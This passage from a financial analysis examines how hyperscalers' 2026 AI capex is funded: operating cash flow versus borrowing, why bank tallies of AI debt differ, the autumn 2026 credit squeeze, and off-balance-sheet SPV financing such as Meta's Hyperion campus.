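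*ln(1/0.69) ÷ ln(1.38) ≈ 1.15 years,*

which falls around the end of August 2026. Epoch AI's own estimate of the crossing was likewise the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI reports that the crossing could fall anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on the starting point chosen for the cash-flow curve, and that adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter. It presents the curves as extrapolations, not as a considered forecast. The extrapolation was still fairly accurate. Over the first nine months of 2026, capex exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in Murugaboopathy's data, which go back to 2011.

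### Differences between the companies

The combined total for the five companies hides large differences between them. In Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast for 2026, Oracle's capex exceeds its operating cash flow by 138 percent, so its cash flow could cover only about 42 percent of that spending. Amazon's capex exceeds its cash flow by 36 percent, so its cash flow could cover about 74 percent. Meta's capex is close to its operating cash flow, and Alphabet's and Microsoft's are slightly below theirs.

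In the third quarter, capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at three of the four largest companies, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not at Microsoft. Murugaboopathy gives the figures for Amazon, Arab48's *"ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026) gives those for Alphabet, and *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives those for Meta and Microsoft.

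| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Most that cash could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 56% |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 82% |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 94% |
| Microsoft | (see below) | 45.2, with finance leases | +18.6 | 100% |

Microsoft's capex figure includes new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. These leases take little cash at signing, so adding $45.2 billion to free cash flow would overstate Microsoft's operating cash flow. Differences in how capex is defined also explain why published totals differ slightly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' spending in the quarter at more than $210 billion, while the *Financial Times* count, as reported by Finance.ua, is $207 billion.

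The share of capex that operating cash flow could cover in a single quarter can be misleading. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, which implies capex of $210.7 billion, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. Operating cash flow could have covered 80 percent of that, compared with 56 percent for the quarter alone. Alphabet's operating cash flow for the quarter included a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union, according to Yicai, and without the fine it could have covered 92 percent of capex. Alphabet was also building up stocks of TPUs, the AI chips that it designs and now sells to other companies. Chips that it makes for sale count as inventory, so their cost reduces operating cash flow and is not part of capex.

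Part of Microsoft's surplus arose because suppliers delivered some rented computing capacity late, so the company spent $45.2 billion instead of the planned $50 billion or so. It also cut its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. If it had spent the full $50 billion in cash, it would still have had almost $14 billion left over.

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies have held up less well than its date for the group. Its trends had capital spending overtaking operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but both companies had negative free cash flow well before then. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips 2026) describes investors as increasingly wary of the spending. One quarter of negative free cash flow doesn't establish a trend, but it is consistent with the faster growth of capital spending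 in 2026, which doubled instead of rising by 70 percent.

An estimate of outside funding should add up the shortfalls company by company, because Microsoft's surplus does not pay for Amazon's servers. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together ran short by about $45 billion. Subtracting Microsoft's surplus would reduce this to $26 billion, but the three companies still had to find the whole $45 billion. Similarly, the five companies' combined deficit of $14 billion for the first nine months is much smaller than what the companies in deficit had to find. The 88 percent therefore overstates what the companies could fund separately.

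### Three rules for dividing the same accounts

Suppose a company generates $100 of operating cash, pays its shareholders $20, borrows $30 and spends $90 on servers. It ends the year with $20 more in the bank. What share of the servers did it pay for with its own cash?

Suppose a company has $100 of operating cash flow, spends $90 on capex, pays out $20 in dividends and share buybacks, and borrows $30. If operating cash goes to capex first, it funds 100 percent of capex. If dividends and buybacks come first, the remaining $80 funds 89 percent. If all the new borrowing goes to capex, operating cash funds the other $60, or 67 percent. All three shares are consistent with the same accounts.

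Applied to the hyperscalers, the rules give these shares:

| Share of capex paid from operating cash | 2025 | January–September 2026 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pays for capex first | 100% | 97% | 88% |
| Dividends and buybacks come out first | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| All new borrowing goes to capex | 60% | not calculated | 50% |

The payouts in the table come from Murugaboopathy. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies paid $37 billion in dividends and spent $13.6 billion on buybacks, which left $492.3 billion of operating cash for $556.9 billion of capex. The full-year 2026 forecast and the 2025 entry both assume that payouts continue at the nine-month rate for the rest of the year. For 2025, nine-month payouts of $115.7 billion give a full-year total of about $154 billion, less than the $187 billion surplus. With the higher estimate of 2026 operating cash flow,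 the payout rule would give about 89 percent instead of 80.

Taking out dividends first is easier to defend than taking out buybacks. Investors treat dividends as a commitment, and the five companies raised them from $33.9 billion to $37 billion even as their free cash flow disappeared. Buybacks fell by 83 percent over the same months. Alphabet and Meta bought back $66.5 billion of their shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same period a year later. If only dividends are taken out first, operating cash flow covers 91 percent of capex for January to September. Taking out buybacks also has an odd effect across companies, because it mostly lowers the figure for Microsoft, which has the healthiest cash flow of the group and made nearly all of the remaining buybacks. Amazon pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022, so its figure is the same as when capex comes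 first.

Cuts to buybacks paid for part of the increase in spending. Capex in the first nine months of 2026 was about $280 billion higher than a year earlier. Operating cash flow rose by $122 billion, which is 44 percent of that increase, and payouts to shareholders fell by $65 billion, which is 23 percent of it. The remaining $92 billion, about a third, had to come from smaller additions to savings, borrowing or share sales. Although cash could cover 97 percent of total capex, growth in operating cash flow covered less than half of the increase.

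The borrowing rule uses figures for new debt from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), which reports that Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow more than $400 billion in 2026, compared with $165 billion in 2025. Subtracting those amounts from capex leaves the 50 and 60 percent in the table. These are the table's weakest numbers, because some borrowing repays old debt and some may be held by separate vehicles whose purchases are not counted in the companies' capex.

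For the third quarter, the filings allow a firmer calculation for Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. If all of it went to capex, Amazon's own cash paid for $27.8 billion of the $75.9 billion total, or 37 percent, compared with 56 percent if operating cash is counted first. But Amazon's operating cash and new debt together exceeded its capex by $14.6 billion, so assigning all the debt to capex awkwardly implies that Amazon kept that much of its own cash for other purposes while borrowing for servers. Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion from share sales. Its own cash covered 82 percent of capex if operating cash is counted first, 44 percent if all the debt went to capex, and 19 percent if the share proceeds did too.

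The cash-first share is the largest share of spending that the companies could have covered without outside funding, and the rest is the least they had to raise. The borrowing rule comes closer to how much lenders actually provided during the year, but it overstates their part when companies borrow to refinance or to build a reserve. The cash-first figure, with shortfalls added up company by company, is the one to use for estimating what would happen to data-centre spending if the bond market closed for a year. Gross borrowing is a better guide to how much lenders would have at stake if the AI business disappointed.

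### Why companies tend to spend their own cash first

Economists start with the cash-first rule because, under pecking order theory, a company prefers to use its own cash, then debt, and then new shares. Managers know more about their company's prospects than outsiders do, so outside investors ask for extra return to protect themselves. They ask for the most on new shares because they suspect that managers sell shares when the price is too high.

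Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, applies pecking order theory to the hyperscalers, using a diagram adapted from a 1988 paper by Fazzari and colleagues. A company's cost of finance stays low and flat while it can invest out of its own cash flow, then steps up when it has to borrow. Until 2026 the hyperscalers could fund their investment from cash flow, so a rise in bond yields hardly affected their plans. Now that they rely on outside finance, Chinn expects higher interest rates to reduce how much they want to invest.

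The collapse in buybacks fits the pecking order theory well. As free cash flow ran out, the companies cut the shareholder payments that they could most easily stop, and so kept more of their own cash, their cheapest source of funds. But the theory in its simplest form does not explain 2025, when the five had $187 billion of cash left after capex and still borrowed $165 billion. Bank of America analysts thought the companies could pay for their near-term capex from cash and were borrowing for flexibility and a better cost of capital, according to Fortune (2025). Debt was still light, and the analysts expected it to equal 75 percent of one year's operating cash flow in 2025, down from 94 percent in 2023.

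A company that expects to need outside money next year may also borrow this year while lenders are willing, which a yearly ratio cannot capture. Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion in a quarter when it was short by $33.5 billion. Alphabet's share sale is harder to reconcile with the theory that companies sell new shares last, because Alphabet also borrowed $29 billion that quarter.

The pecking order therefore supports the cash-first rule as a default but doesn't prove it for any one company. Operating cash belongs to the shareholders, who would otherwise receive it or see it invested elsewhere, and Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft counts the hyperscalers' own contribution as equity. Yicai reports that S&P expects free cash flow at six large companies, the usual five and SpaceX, to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If so, these companies will not be on the flat part of Chinn's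 curve for some years.

### A three-way split that depends on a remainder

In *Who is paying for AI?*, an essay on his own website, Bahure (2026) splits his $786 billion total for the 2026 build-out into about 60 percent internal cash, 22 percent corporate bonds, and 18 percent off-balance-sheet vehicles and private credit. It is one of the few published splits that include a figure for cash. The total combines $646 billion of reported capex with about $140 billion of off-balance-sheet finance, which he adds because projects such as Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana never pass through the company's capex. The bond share is based on a Bank of America forecast of $175 billion.

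That leaves cash:

*786 − 175 − 140 = 471, or 60 percent.*

The $140 billion is added to the total and then subtracted, so the dollar amount for cash is reported capex minus bonds, as in Morgan Stanley's 2025 split. This is the borrowing rule with an extra category in the denominator. Halving the off-balance-sheet finance would raise the cash share to 66 percent, and doubling it would lower the share to 51 percent, although the hyperscalers would have spent the same amount of their own money in each case.

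Bahure also writes that capital spending will roughly equal operating cash flow in 2026. Under the cash-first rule, the companies' cash would then cover all $646 billion, which is 82 percent of his total rather than 60 percent. The other $175 billion of operating cash must go to shareholders, acquisitions, stakes in other companies or cash held in the bank, but his split leaves out those uses. He calls the shares estimates, but he treats the bond total as firmer than a forecast deserves.

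Replacing the bond forecast with Morgan Stanley's $400 billion would reduce the cash share to 31 percent. Replacing reported capex with Van Nieuwerburgh's $801 billion, with the other numbers unchanged, would raise it to 67 percent, even though the companies' cash is under more strain at $801 billion than at $646 billion. The share rises because the method counts every extra dollar of capex as cash unless someone also raises the bond forecast.

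Bahure's $315 billion of borrowing also includes about $25 billion of high-yield debt, the kind that companies with weak credit ratings issue. He notes that all five hyperscalers had investment-grade ratings, so at least that $25 billion seems to belong to companies such as CoreWeave, whose purchases are not in the $646 billion of hyperscaler capex. The total and the funding therefore cover different groups of companies, and the resulting error ends up in the cash figure, which is calculated as the remainder. The 60 percent is best read as one person's rough estimate for May 2026, not as a measurement comparable to the company accounts.

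### What the accounts leave out

Capex mixes AI with other spending, and company accounts give only a rough idea of the proportions. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Amazon attributes the $94.8 billion rise in its capex over the past year primarily to AI. If the whole increase went to AI and none of the earlier spending did, AI would account for 45 percent of capex in the latest twelve months. The true share is surely higher, because Amazon was already building for AI a year earlier.

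Counting non-AI spending in capex affects the funding share as well as the total. If a company would have built its warehouses anyway, it has in effect borrowed for the servers. Suppose a quarter of the hyperscalers' $801 billion had nothing to do with AI and was paid for first from their cash. Then $508 billion of cash would remain for $601 billion of AI capex, and the cash-first share would fall from 88 to 85 percent. If half the capex were unrelated to AI, the share would be 77 percent.

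The accounts also combine spending around the world, so dividing the companies' capex by American GDP or comparing it with an American construction forecast mixes global and domestic figures. Goldman Sachs estimated that $581 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would take place in the United States, according to Econbrowser.

The ratio understates spending on leased capacity. Epoch AI reasonably leaves new finance leases out of capex because it compares cash going out with cash coming in. Later repayments of principal count as financing cash flows, so they never enter either side of the ratio. Ordinary rent does reduce operating cash flow, but only as the company pays it each year, while a purchase would have entered capex at once. A hyperscaler that leased half the capacity it had planned to build would look much more self-sufficient this year but would face larger payments later. Alphabet's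 finance chief has warned that the company's reliance on outside computing capacity may reduce profit margins, according to Arab48.

Circular financing can also inflate operating cash flow. According to Bahure, OpenAI has raised more than $170 billion of equity, including $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI also buys computing from Amazon. Amazon records its purchase of OpenAI shares as an investing outflow, but not as capex. If OpenAI spends some of that money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon records it as operating cash flow. Capex then looks smaller relative to operating cash flow, even though the money was originally Amazon's. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow comes from their own investments in this way, because the accounts do not trace customers' payments to their source.

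The largest gap in this series is that it covers only the five hyperscalers. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Its 2026 plan equals 11 percent of the five hyperscalers' capex but is not included. Many data-centre developers, infrastructure funds and project vehicles are private and publish no cash-flow statements, so the share of their spending that comes from their own earnings is unknown, and their borrowing has to be measured from debt records.

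## Counts of AI-related bonds and loans issued

To estimate AI debt, banks and data firms pick out the year's bonds and loans that seem related to AI and add up their values in dollars. The published totals for 2025 range from $125 billion to $322 billion, mainly because each analyst picks a different set of deals.

### Which deals to count

Counts of AI-related debt vary widely depending on which borrowers they include. In Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), a podcast transcript from the summer, the bank's head of credit strategy, Amanda Lynam, puts AI-related debt at nearly $500 billion for the year so far. The five hyperscalers issued only 40 percent of it. ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reports that the 31 companies JPMorgan follows had more than $576 billion of bonds outstanding in August. That figure includes bonds from earlier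 years, so it is not comparable with a count of one year's sales. Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* gives Wells Fargo's figure of $623 billion for 2026, which covers the whole technology sector. Analysts who treat Amazon as an AI borrower usually count all its bonds, including any that pay for warehouses.

Some counts include only bonds sold in dollars. Matt Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, reports in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that in 2026 Amazon sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies. Alphabet sold $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies, and Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each. A dollar-only count would miss 31 percent of this $229 billion total. The bond manager PIMCO (2026) counts even more narrowly, including only bonds that qualify for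 the main indices. When it wrote, it had found $136 billion of them from hyperscalers, plus $58 billion of issuance tied to data centres.

Three institutions' totals for the hyperscalers' bonds nearly match once the currencies are separated. 高, in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车*, reports Morgan Stanley's figures to the end of September: $132 billion of investment-grade bonds from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and about $72 billion of hyperscaler bonds in foreign currencies. Brill gives $133 billion and $71 billion. Goldman's count for the five companies reached $296 billion on 3 November, according to The Tribune's *AI-related debt exposure touches USD 687 billion as financing commitments mount*. The companies announced about $67 billion of that after 29 October, and the remaining $229 billion matches Brill's figure. Brill's article appeared at the end of November, but he writes that Microsoft had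 sold no bonds, so his figures probably date from before Microsoft's sale. The three institutions presumably work from the same public announcements, so their agreement shows that these bonds are easy to count but doesn't independently confirm the totals.

The counts for 2025 are less consistent, even for the same five companies. Fortune reported Goldman's figure as $121 billion in November 2025, but the bank now gives $108 billion for the whole year. Morgan Stanley gives $165 billion. The higher figures may include bank loans, or the $27 billion that an SPV borrowed to build Meta's Hyperion campus.

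Private loans are much harder to find than bonds. In a guide republished by Carrier Management, an insurance trade journal, Bloomberg reporters found at least $200 billion of debt raised by AI companies and projects in 2025, and warned that this was probably a serious undercount because many deals are private.

Estimates of how fast data-centre lending grew depend on which projects count as AI. According to the Bloomberg guide, the data firm IJGlobal counted about $170 billion of project-finance loans for data centres in 2025, 57 percent more than in 2024, which implies about $108 billion for 2024. UBS counted $125 billion of AI data-centre and project financing by November 2025, about eight times the $15 billion it counted for the same period of 2024, according to The Star's *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025), a Reuters report. The two counts are fairly close for 2025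 but differ about sevenfold for 2024, probably because UBS left out older kinds of data centre.

Refinancing can increase the count of debt issued without funding any new servers. CoreWeave sold $3.75 billion of bonds in 2025 to replace existing debt. Quynh Tran of Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp. told Bloomberg how a bank might lend $10 billion to build a campus of ten buildings, then refinance the loan with $1 billion of bonds as each building is completed. Counting every deal would eventually give $20 billion of debt for a $10 billion campus.

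### The published totals

Several of these totals come from secondhand reports. *'빚투 폭증' 우려에 9월 AI 관련 부채조달액 절반 뚝*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, takes Morgan Stanley's total from the *Financial Times*. Asianet Newsable (2026) gives Goldman's July figure in an article about an investment newsletter. That figure agrees with the "nearly $500 billion" in Goldman's own podcast, but the $322 billion for 2025 lacks similar confirmation. Bloomberg's 2026 total appears in The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* (2026). JPMorgan's total comes from a Bloomberg story in Mint, *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), and Bank of America's comes from Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026).

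| Who counted | Billions of dollars | Period | Coverage | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 125 | 2025, to November | AI data-centre and project financing | Reuters, in The Star |
| Bloomberg | at least 200 | 2025 | AI companies and projects; misses many private deals | Carrier Management |
| Morgan Stanley | 216 | 2025 | AI-related debt worldwide | 高 |
| Goldman Sachs | 322 | 2025 | AI-related debt | Asianet Newsable |
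| Goldman Sachs | 489 | 2026, to 22 July | AI-related debt | Asianet Newsable |
| Bank of America | 309 | 2026, to August | Investment-grade debt only | Mint |
| Morgan Stanley | 466 (101 a year earlier) | 2026, to September | AI-related debt worldwide, some of it private | *Financial Times*, in SBS |
| Bloomberg | 300 | 2026, to late October | Investment-grade debt only | The Daily Upside |
| Goldman Sachs | 687 | 2026, to 3 November | Syndicated debt worldwide | The Tribune |
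| JPMorgan | 368 | 2026 | Investment-grade bonds worldwide | Bloomberg, in Mint |
| JPMorgan | 450 | 2027 (forecast) | Public investment-grade debt | Bloomberg, in Mint |

The investment-grade totals are consistent with one another. Morgan Stanley counted $306 billion in the American market from January to August, close to Bank of America's $309 billion, and then nothing in September. Bloomberg's late-October total of $300 billion is slightly lower. JPMorgan's $368 billion exceeds Bloomberg's total by almost exactly the $67 billion that the hyperscalers sold around the start of November, but the match may be partly coincidental because JPMorgan counts bonds worldwide. It is also unclear from Bloomberg's story whether the $368 billion is a total to date or a full-year estimate.

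### Why Goldman's total is higher than Morgan Stanley's

Goldman counted $489 billion by 22 July, while Morgan Stanley counted only $466 billion by the end of September. The difference is larger when the two counts are compared at similar dates. Morgan Stanley had counted about $236 billion by the end of May, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026), and then $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September, which leaves $94 billion for July and August together. Its monthly figures fell steadily after June, and September's was less than half of August's, so July and August must each have been about $47 billion. Unless the bank has revised its earlier figures, its total at the end of July was about $396 billion, or $93 billion less than Goldman's 22 July count. For 2025 the difference was $106 billion.

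Goldman and Morgan Stanley count nearly the same amount for the five hyperscalers, so the difference between their counts comes from other borrowers. In July, Goldman had counted about $295 billion from companies and projects outside the five. By the end of September, Morgan Stanley had counted $212 billion from outside its own list of large borrowers, which adds SpaceX to the five. SpaceX seems to account for about $25 billion, so including it with the other borrowers would raise Morgan Stanley's figure only to $237 billion.

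Private deals can't explain the gap between Goldman's and Morgan Stanley's totals either. Morgan Stanley includes them, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球科技業AI相關舉債金額 9月劇減*, a Taiwanese report. Goldman's total covers syndicated markets, in which banks arrange debt and sell it to groups of investors. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) lists private-market data-centre deals separately, at nearly $200 billion since the start of 2025. Adding them to Goldman's total would widen the gap.

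The most likely explanation for the gap is that Goldman includes more companies or more bank loans. Its analysts count borrowing by neoclouds, chip makers and utilities as AI borrowing, while another bank might leave out a power company's bond. Syndicated construction loans could also explain the gap, since IJGlobal's $170 billion for 2025 exceeds the difference between the two counts that year. Press reports on the counts do not list the borrowers, so this is a guess.

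### Why debt divided by capex does not give a share

Goldman's analysts divide debt by capex. Lynam said that the hyperscalers' $108 billion of debt in 2025 equalled 27 percent of their capex and that she expected about a third in 2026. By early November the $296 billion was already 36 percent of the year's capex, according to 赵. Wells Fargo's analysts estimate that the bond market has financed around a third of AI capex this year. Both calculations treat every borrowed dollar as spent on capex, as does the borrowing rule applied to company accounts above.

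Company accounts suggest that much of the borrowed money did not fund capex. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $14 billion, and they paid $51 billion to shareholders. They therefore needed about $65 billion from outside or from savings, but they had sold $194 billion of debt by the summer. Microsoft's surplus lowers the combined figure, so the other four needed more than $65 billion, but probably not $129 billion more.

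Refinancing does not seem to account for the rest. Brill writes that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. Goldman's counts for 2025 and for 2026 up to 29 October total $337 billion. If the companies had used most of the new bonds to repay old ones, their total debt would have grown much less. They must instead have kept the extra money in their bank accounts or spent it on acquisitions and stakes in other companies, such as Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI.

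According to Lynam, the companies are borrowing ahead of several years of investment. JPMorgan's strategists expect this to continue because most projects take years to build and are funded at the start. In their words, "funding in 2027 is really for 2028." The ratio of bonds to capex therefore depends heavily on which year's capex is used. The strategists expect AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, which implies a little over $700 billion in 2026. This year's $368 billion of investment-grade bonds equals about half of 2026 capex but only 26 percent of 2027 capex. The choice of year will matter less if spending levels off in 2028, as the strategists expect.

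The debt and spending figures also have to cover the same companies. Dividing Goldman's $687 billion of debt by Van Nieuwerburgh's $801 billion of hyperscaler capex gives 86 percent, but more than half of that debt belongs to companies whose purchases are not in the $801 billion. Dividing instead by the $1 trillion of worldwide AI investment in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives 69 percent. This is closer to like-for-like, but the debt figure still includes refinancing and money the borrowers have not spent.

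Some reports confuse debt with capex. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) describes about $500 billion of technology borrowing in nine months and adds that Goldman expects a rise to $1.2 trillion in 2027, but Goldman's $1.2 trillion forecast is for hyperscaler capex. 赵 reports that Goldman expects $440 billion of debt from the hyperscalers and about $300 billion from separate projects.

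### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Morgan Stanley's monthly count fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, when no AI company sold an investment-grade bond in the United States. Companies with weaker credit ratings still raised about $14 billion, including about $10 billion by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Early in the year, the bank had expected this group to raise about $20 billion in all of 2026.

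Morgan Stanley's analysts called the slowdown a pause and blamed it on heavy borrowing over the summer, difficulties with permits and power, and rising interest rates. Some of the tightening was unrelated to AI, since the yield on ten-year American government bonds had risen above 5.3 percent, its highest since 2002. But lenders were also growing warier of AI companies. In September, investors bought more than $9 billion a week of insurance against default by seven large technology companies, up from $2 billion a week in July, according to The Daily Upside. Insurers that buy long-dated bonds had begun to hold back before that. Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman's credit sales desk, said on the bank's podcast that early in the year about 15 insurers had placed orders of $50 million or more for the 30-year bonds in large AI deals, and that the number had halved by the end of June.

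In October the market split between strong and weak borrowers. Leveraged finance for AI fell to $5 billion, all of it one loan to Volta Infrastructure Holdings at a yield above 11 percent, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026). Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 15 percent. Mills (2026) reported mid-month in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit on AI lending. Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for customers, so he had reason to exaggerate, but Morgan Stanley's count for October supports his claim.

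At the end of the month, the five hyperscalers returned to the market and sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week, including Microsoft's first dollar bond since 2017. They had to pay more than usual. In early November, AI borrowers offered an average of about 0.18 percentage points above the yield on comparable existing bonds, while other companies offered less than 0.07. That is still a small cost next to CoreWeave's. Goldman's analysts attributed the rush to the companies' negative free cash flow in the third quarter and their wish to raise some of 2027's money while they could.

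This week's borrowing raised the hyperscalers' share of Goldman's total for the year from about 37 percent on 29 October to 43 percent on 3 November. Their share had been 40 percent in July. The monthly shares moved much more, because leveraged finance provided about 60 percent of Morgan Stanley's small September total and then almost stopped. If the hyperscalers were partly borrowing early for 2027, their share may fall again. Lynam's team expected the usual drop in bond sales in December.

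Morgan Stanley's analysts expected little new leveraged finance before the end of the year. They thought developers might have to pay lenders more for construction risk, repay more of a loan before refinancing it, or find tenants with better credit. Financing also became harder after candidates who had promised to restrict data centres did well in the November elections. 赵 reports Goldman's estimate that local moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Oracle had already declared force majeure at a planned site in New Mexico because of trouble getting electricity, which put an $18 billion loan under strain.

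Companies also began to use funding other than bonds. SpaceX arranged a $40 billion chip-leasing deal with the investment firm Apollo, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Counts of debt will exclude Meta's share sale, and will include SpaceX's lease only if they cover borrowing by the entity that buys the chips.

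## Leases and special-purpose vehicles: what deal documents show

Rating reports and securities filings cover some of the rent and borrowing missing from company accounts and tallies of AI debt. They describe one project at a time, so they aren't enough on their own to estimate each funding source's share of total spending, but they show who lent, on what terms, and what the technology company promised in return.

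### How a company gets a data centre without reporting the debt

White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, a law firm's guide, and the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short note from March, describe much the same arrangement:

1. An investment firm and a technology company set up a joint venture, in which the technology company takes a minority stake.
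2. The joint venture owns an SPV, and the SPV owns the land, the buildings and sometimes the servers.
3. The SPV borrows most of the cost by selling debt privately to large investors.
4. The technology company signs a lease, and its rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
5. The technology company may also protect the lenders with a guarantee, for example by promising that the building will be worth at least a set amount when the lease ends. This is a residual-value guarantee.

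The technology company does not report the SPV's debt as its own if its accountants judge that it does not control the SPV. Under American accounting rules, the company records a lease as a liability only when the lease begins, which may be years after signing if the landlord still has to build the data centre. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. A residual-value guarantee becomes a liability only when the company thinks it will probably have to pay.

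The BIS note calls the result "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off company balance sheets. Shadow borrowing usually costs more. White & Case puts the interest rate on private credit at 1.5 to 2 percentage points above that on a bank's construction loan, but private lenders have put up very large sums for single projects. Banks also give the SPVs credit lines, and the BIS note warns that trouble could reach the banks through those lines if an SPV failed to refinance its debt.

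### Meta's Hyperion campus

In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh examines the financing of Hyperion, a campus of about 2 GW that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80 percent of it to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion. At that price, all of the equity was worth about $3.1 billion and Meta's remaining stake about $0.6 billion. In October 2025, a special-purpose vehicle named Beignet Investor borrowed $27 billion, roughly 90 percent of the $30 billion cost. Meta's own debt share at the end of that year was 25 percent with its equity at book value and 4 percent at market value.

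Meta is the only tenant. Its rent starts in 2029, when the campus is expected to open, and it has arranged five consecutive four-year leases ending in 2049, when the debt matures. The lenders wanted twenty years of rent, but Meta wanted to be able to leave because it doesn't know what kind of data centre it will need in the 2040s. At each renewal, Meta may therefore give up all or part of the campus. The owners then sell that part, and if the price is below a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. To use invented numbers, if the minimum were $20 billion and the sale raised $12 billion, Meta would pay $8 billion.

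Moody's puts Meta's guarantee at up to $28 billion, according to *Fortune*, as cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books*. That is slightly more than the debt, so the lenders are relying on Meta far more than on the resale value of the buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta records neither the later rent nor the guarantee as a liability, and says one of the two is certain to fall due. Meta would owe neither if it left and a buyer paid more than the guaranteed minimum. However, Meta is most likely to leave if demand for computing falls, which would also reduce what buyers would pay.

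The debt yielded 6.58 percent, at least a percentage point more than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would have paid on its own bonds. He puts the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* puts it at roughly $6.5 billion. One percentage point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, or about $6.5 billion over 24 years if the SPV repays no principal until the end. The lower figure would fit gradual repayment.

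City AM calls this premium the price of an accounting choice. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the choice makes sense for Meta because shareholders value it like a software company, and a large visible debt might cost it far more in share price than in interest. Part of the premium may also pay for the right to leave the lease every four years, though the guarantee cancels much of that right's value. Meta wasn't short of lenders. Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) reports that it raised about $60 billion that October, only half of it off its balance sheet.

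The $30 billion for Hyperion probably doesn't include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard prices, buildings and power connections for 2 GW cost about $26 billion, and computing equipment another $56 billion. If Meta buys the equipment itself, the whole campus will cost over $80 billion. The $27 billion of debt would then cover about a third of the total, compared with 90 percent of the property deal alone. Any borrowing by Meta to buy the chips would raise the debt share.

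The SPV will also pay its contractors over several years, so a table of 2025 funding should not show all $27 billion as spent that year.

### Who bought the Hyperion debt

Writers disagree about what kind of debt this was. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes $27 billion of loans from private credit funds. High Yield Harry's *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, a newsletter for credit investors, also describes loans, totaling $27.3 billion and led by PIMCO. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of bonds in the same deal, in a sale arranged by Morgan Stanley. Fortune calls the deal the largest private-debt offering ever, while Van Nieuwerburgh calls it the largest investment-grade corporate debt issue in American history.

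Hyperion's debt is a bond in form, but one sold privately to institutions, which settles part of the disagreement. According to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unofficial commentary on the deal documents, the SPV sold notes under Rule 144A and Regulation S, priced on 16 October 2025. Rule 144A lets large institutions trade securities not registered for public sale, and Regulation S covers sales outside the United States. S&P rated the notes A+, one notch below Meta. The debt does not look much like private credit in the narrow sense that Aldasoro and colleagues use.

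The label "insurers' money" is also defensible, because PIMCO and BlackRock mostly invest clients' money, including that of insurers and pension funds. The BIS note lists insurers among the investors that these SPVs tie more closely to the hyperscalers. But no public document lists the final holders of Hyperion's debt, so any figure for the insurers' share would be a guess.

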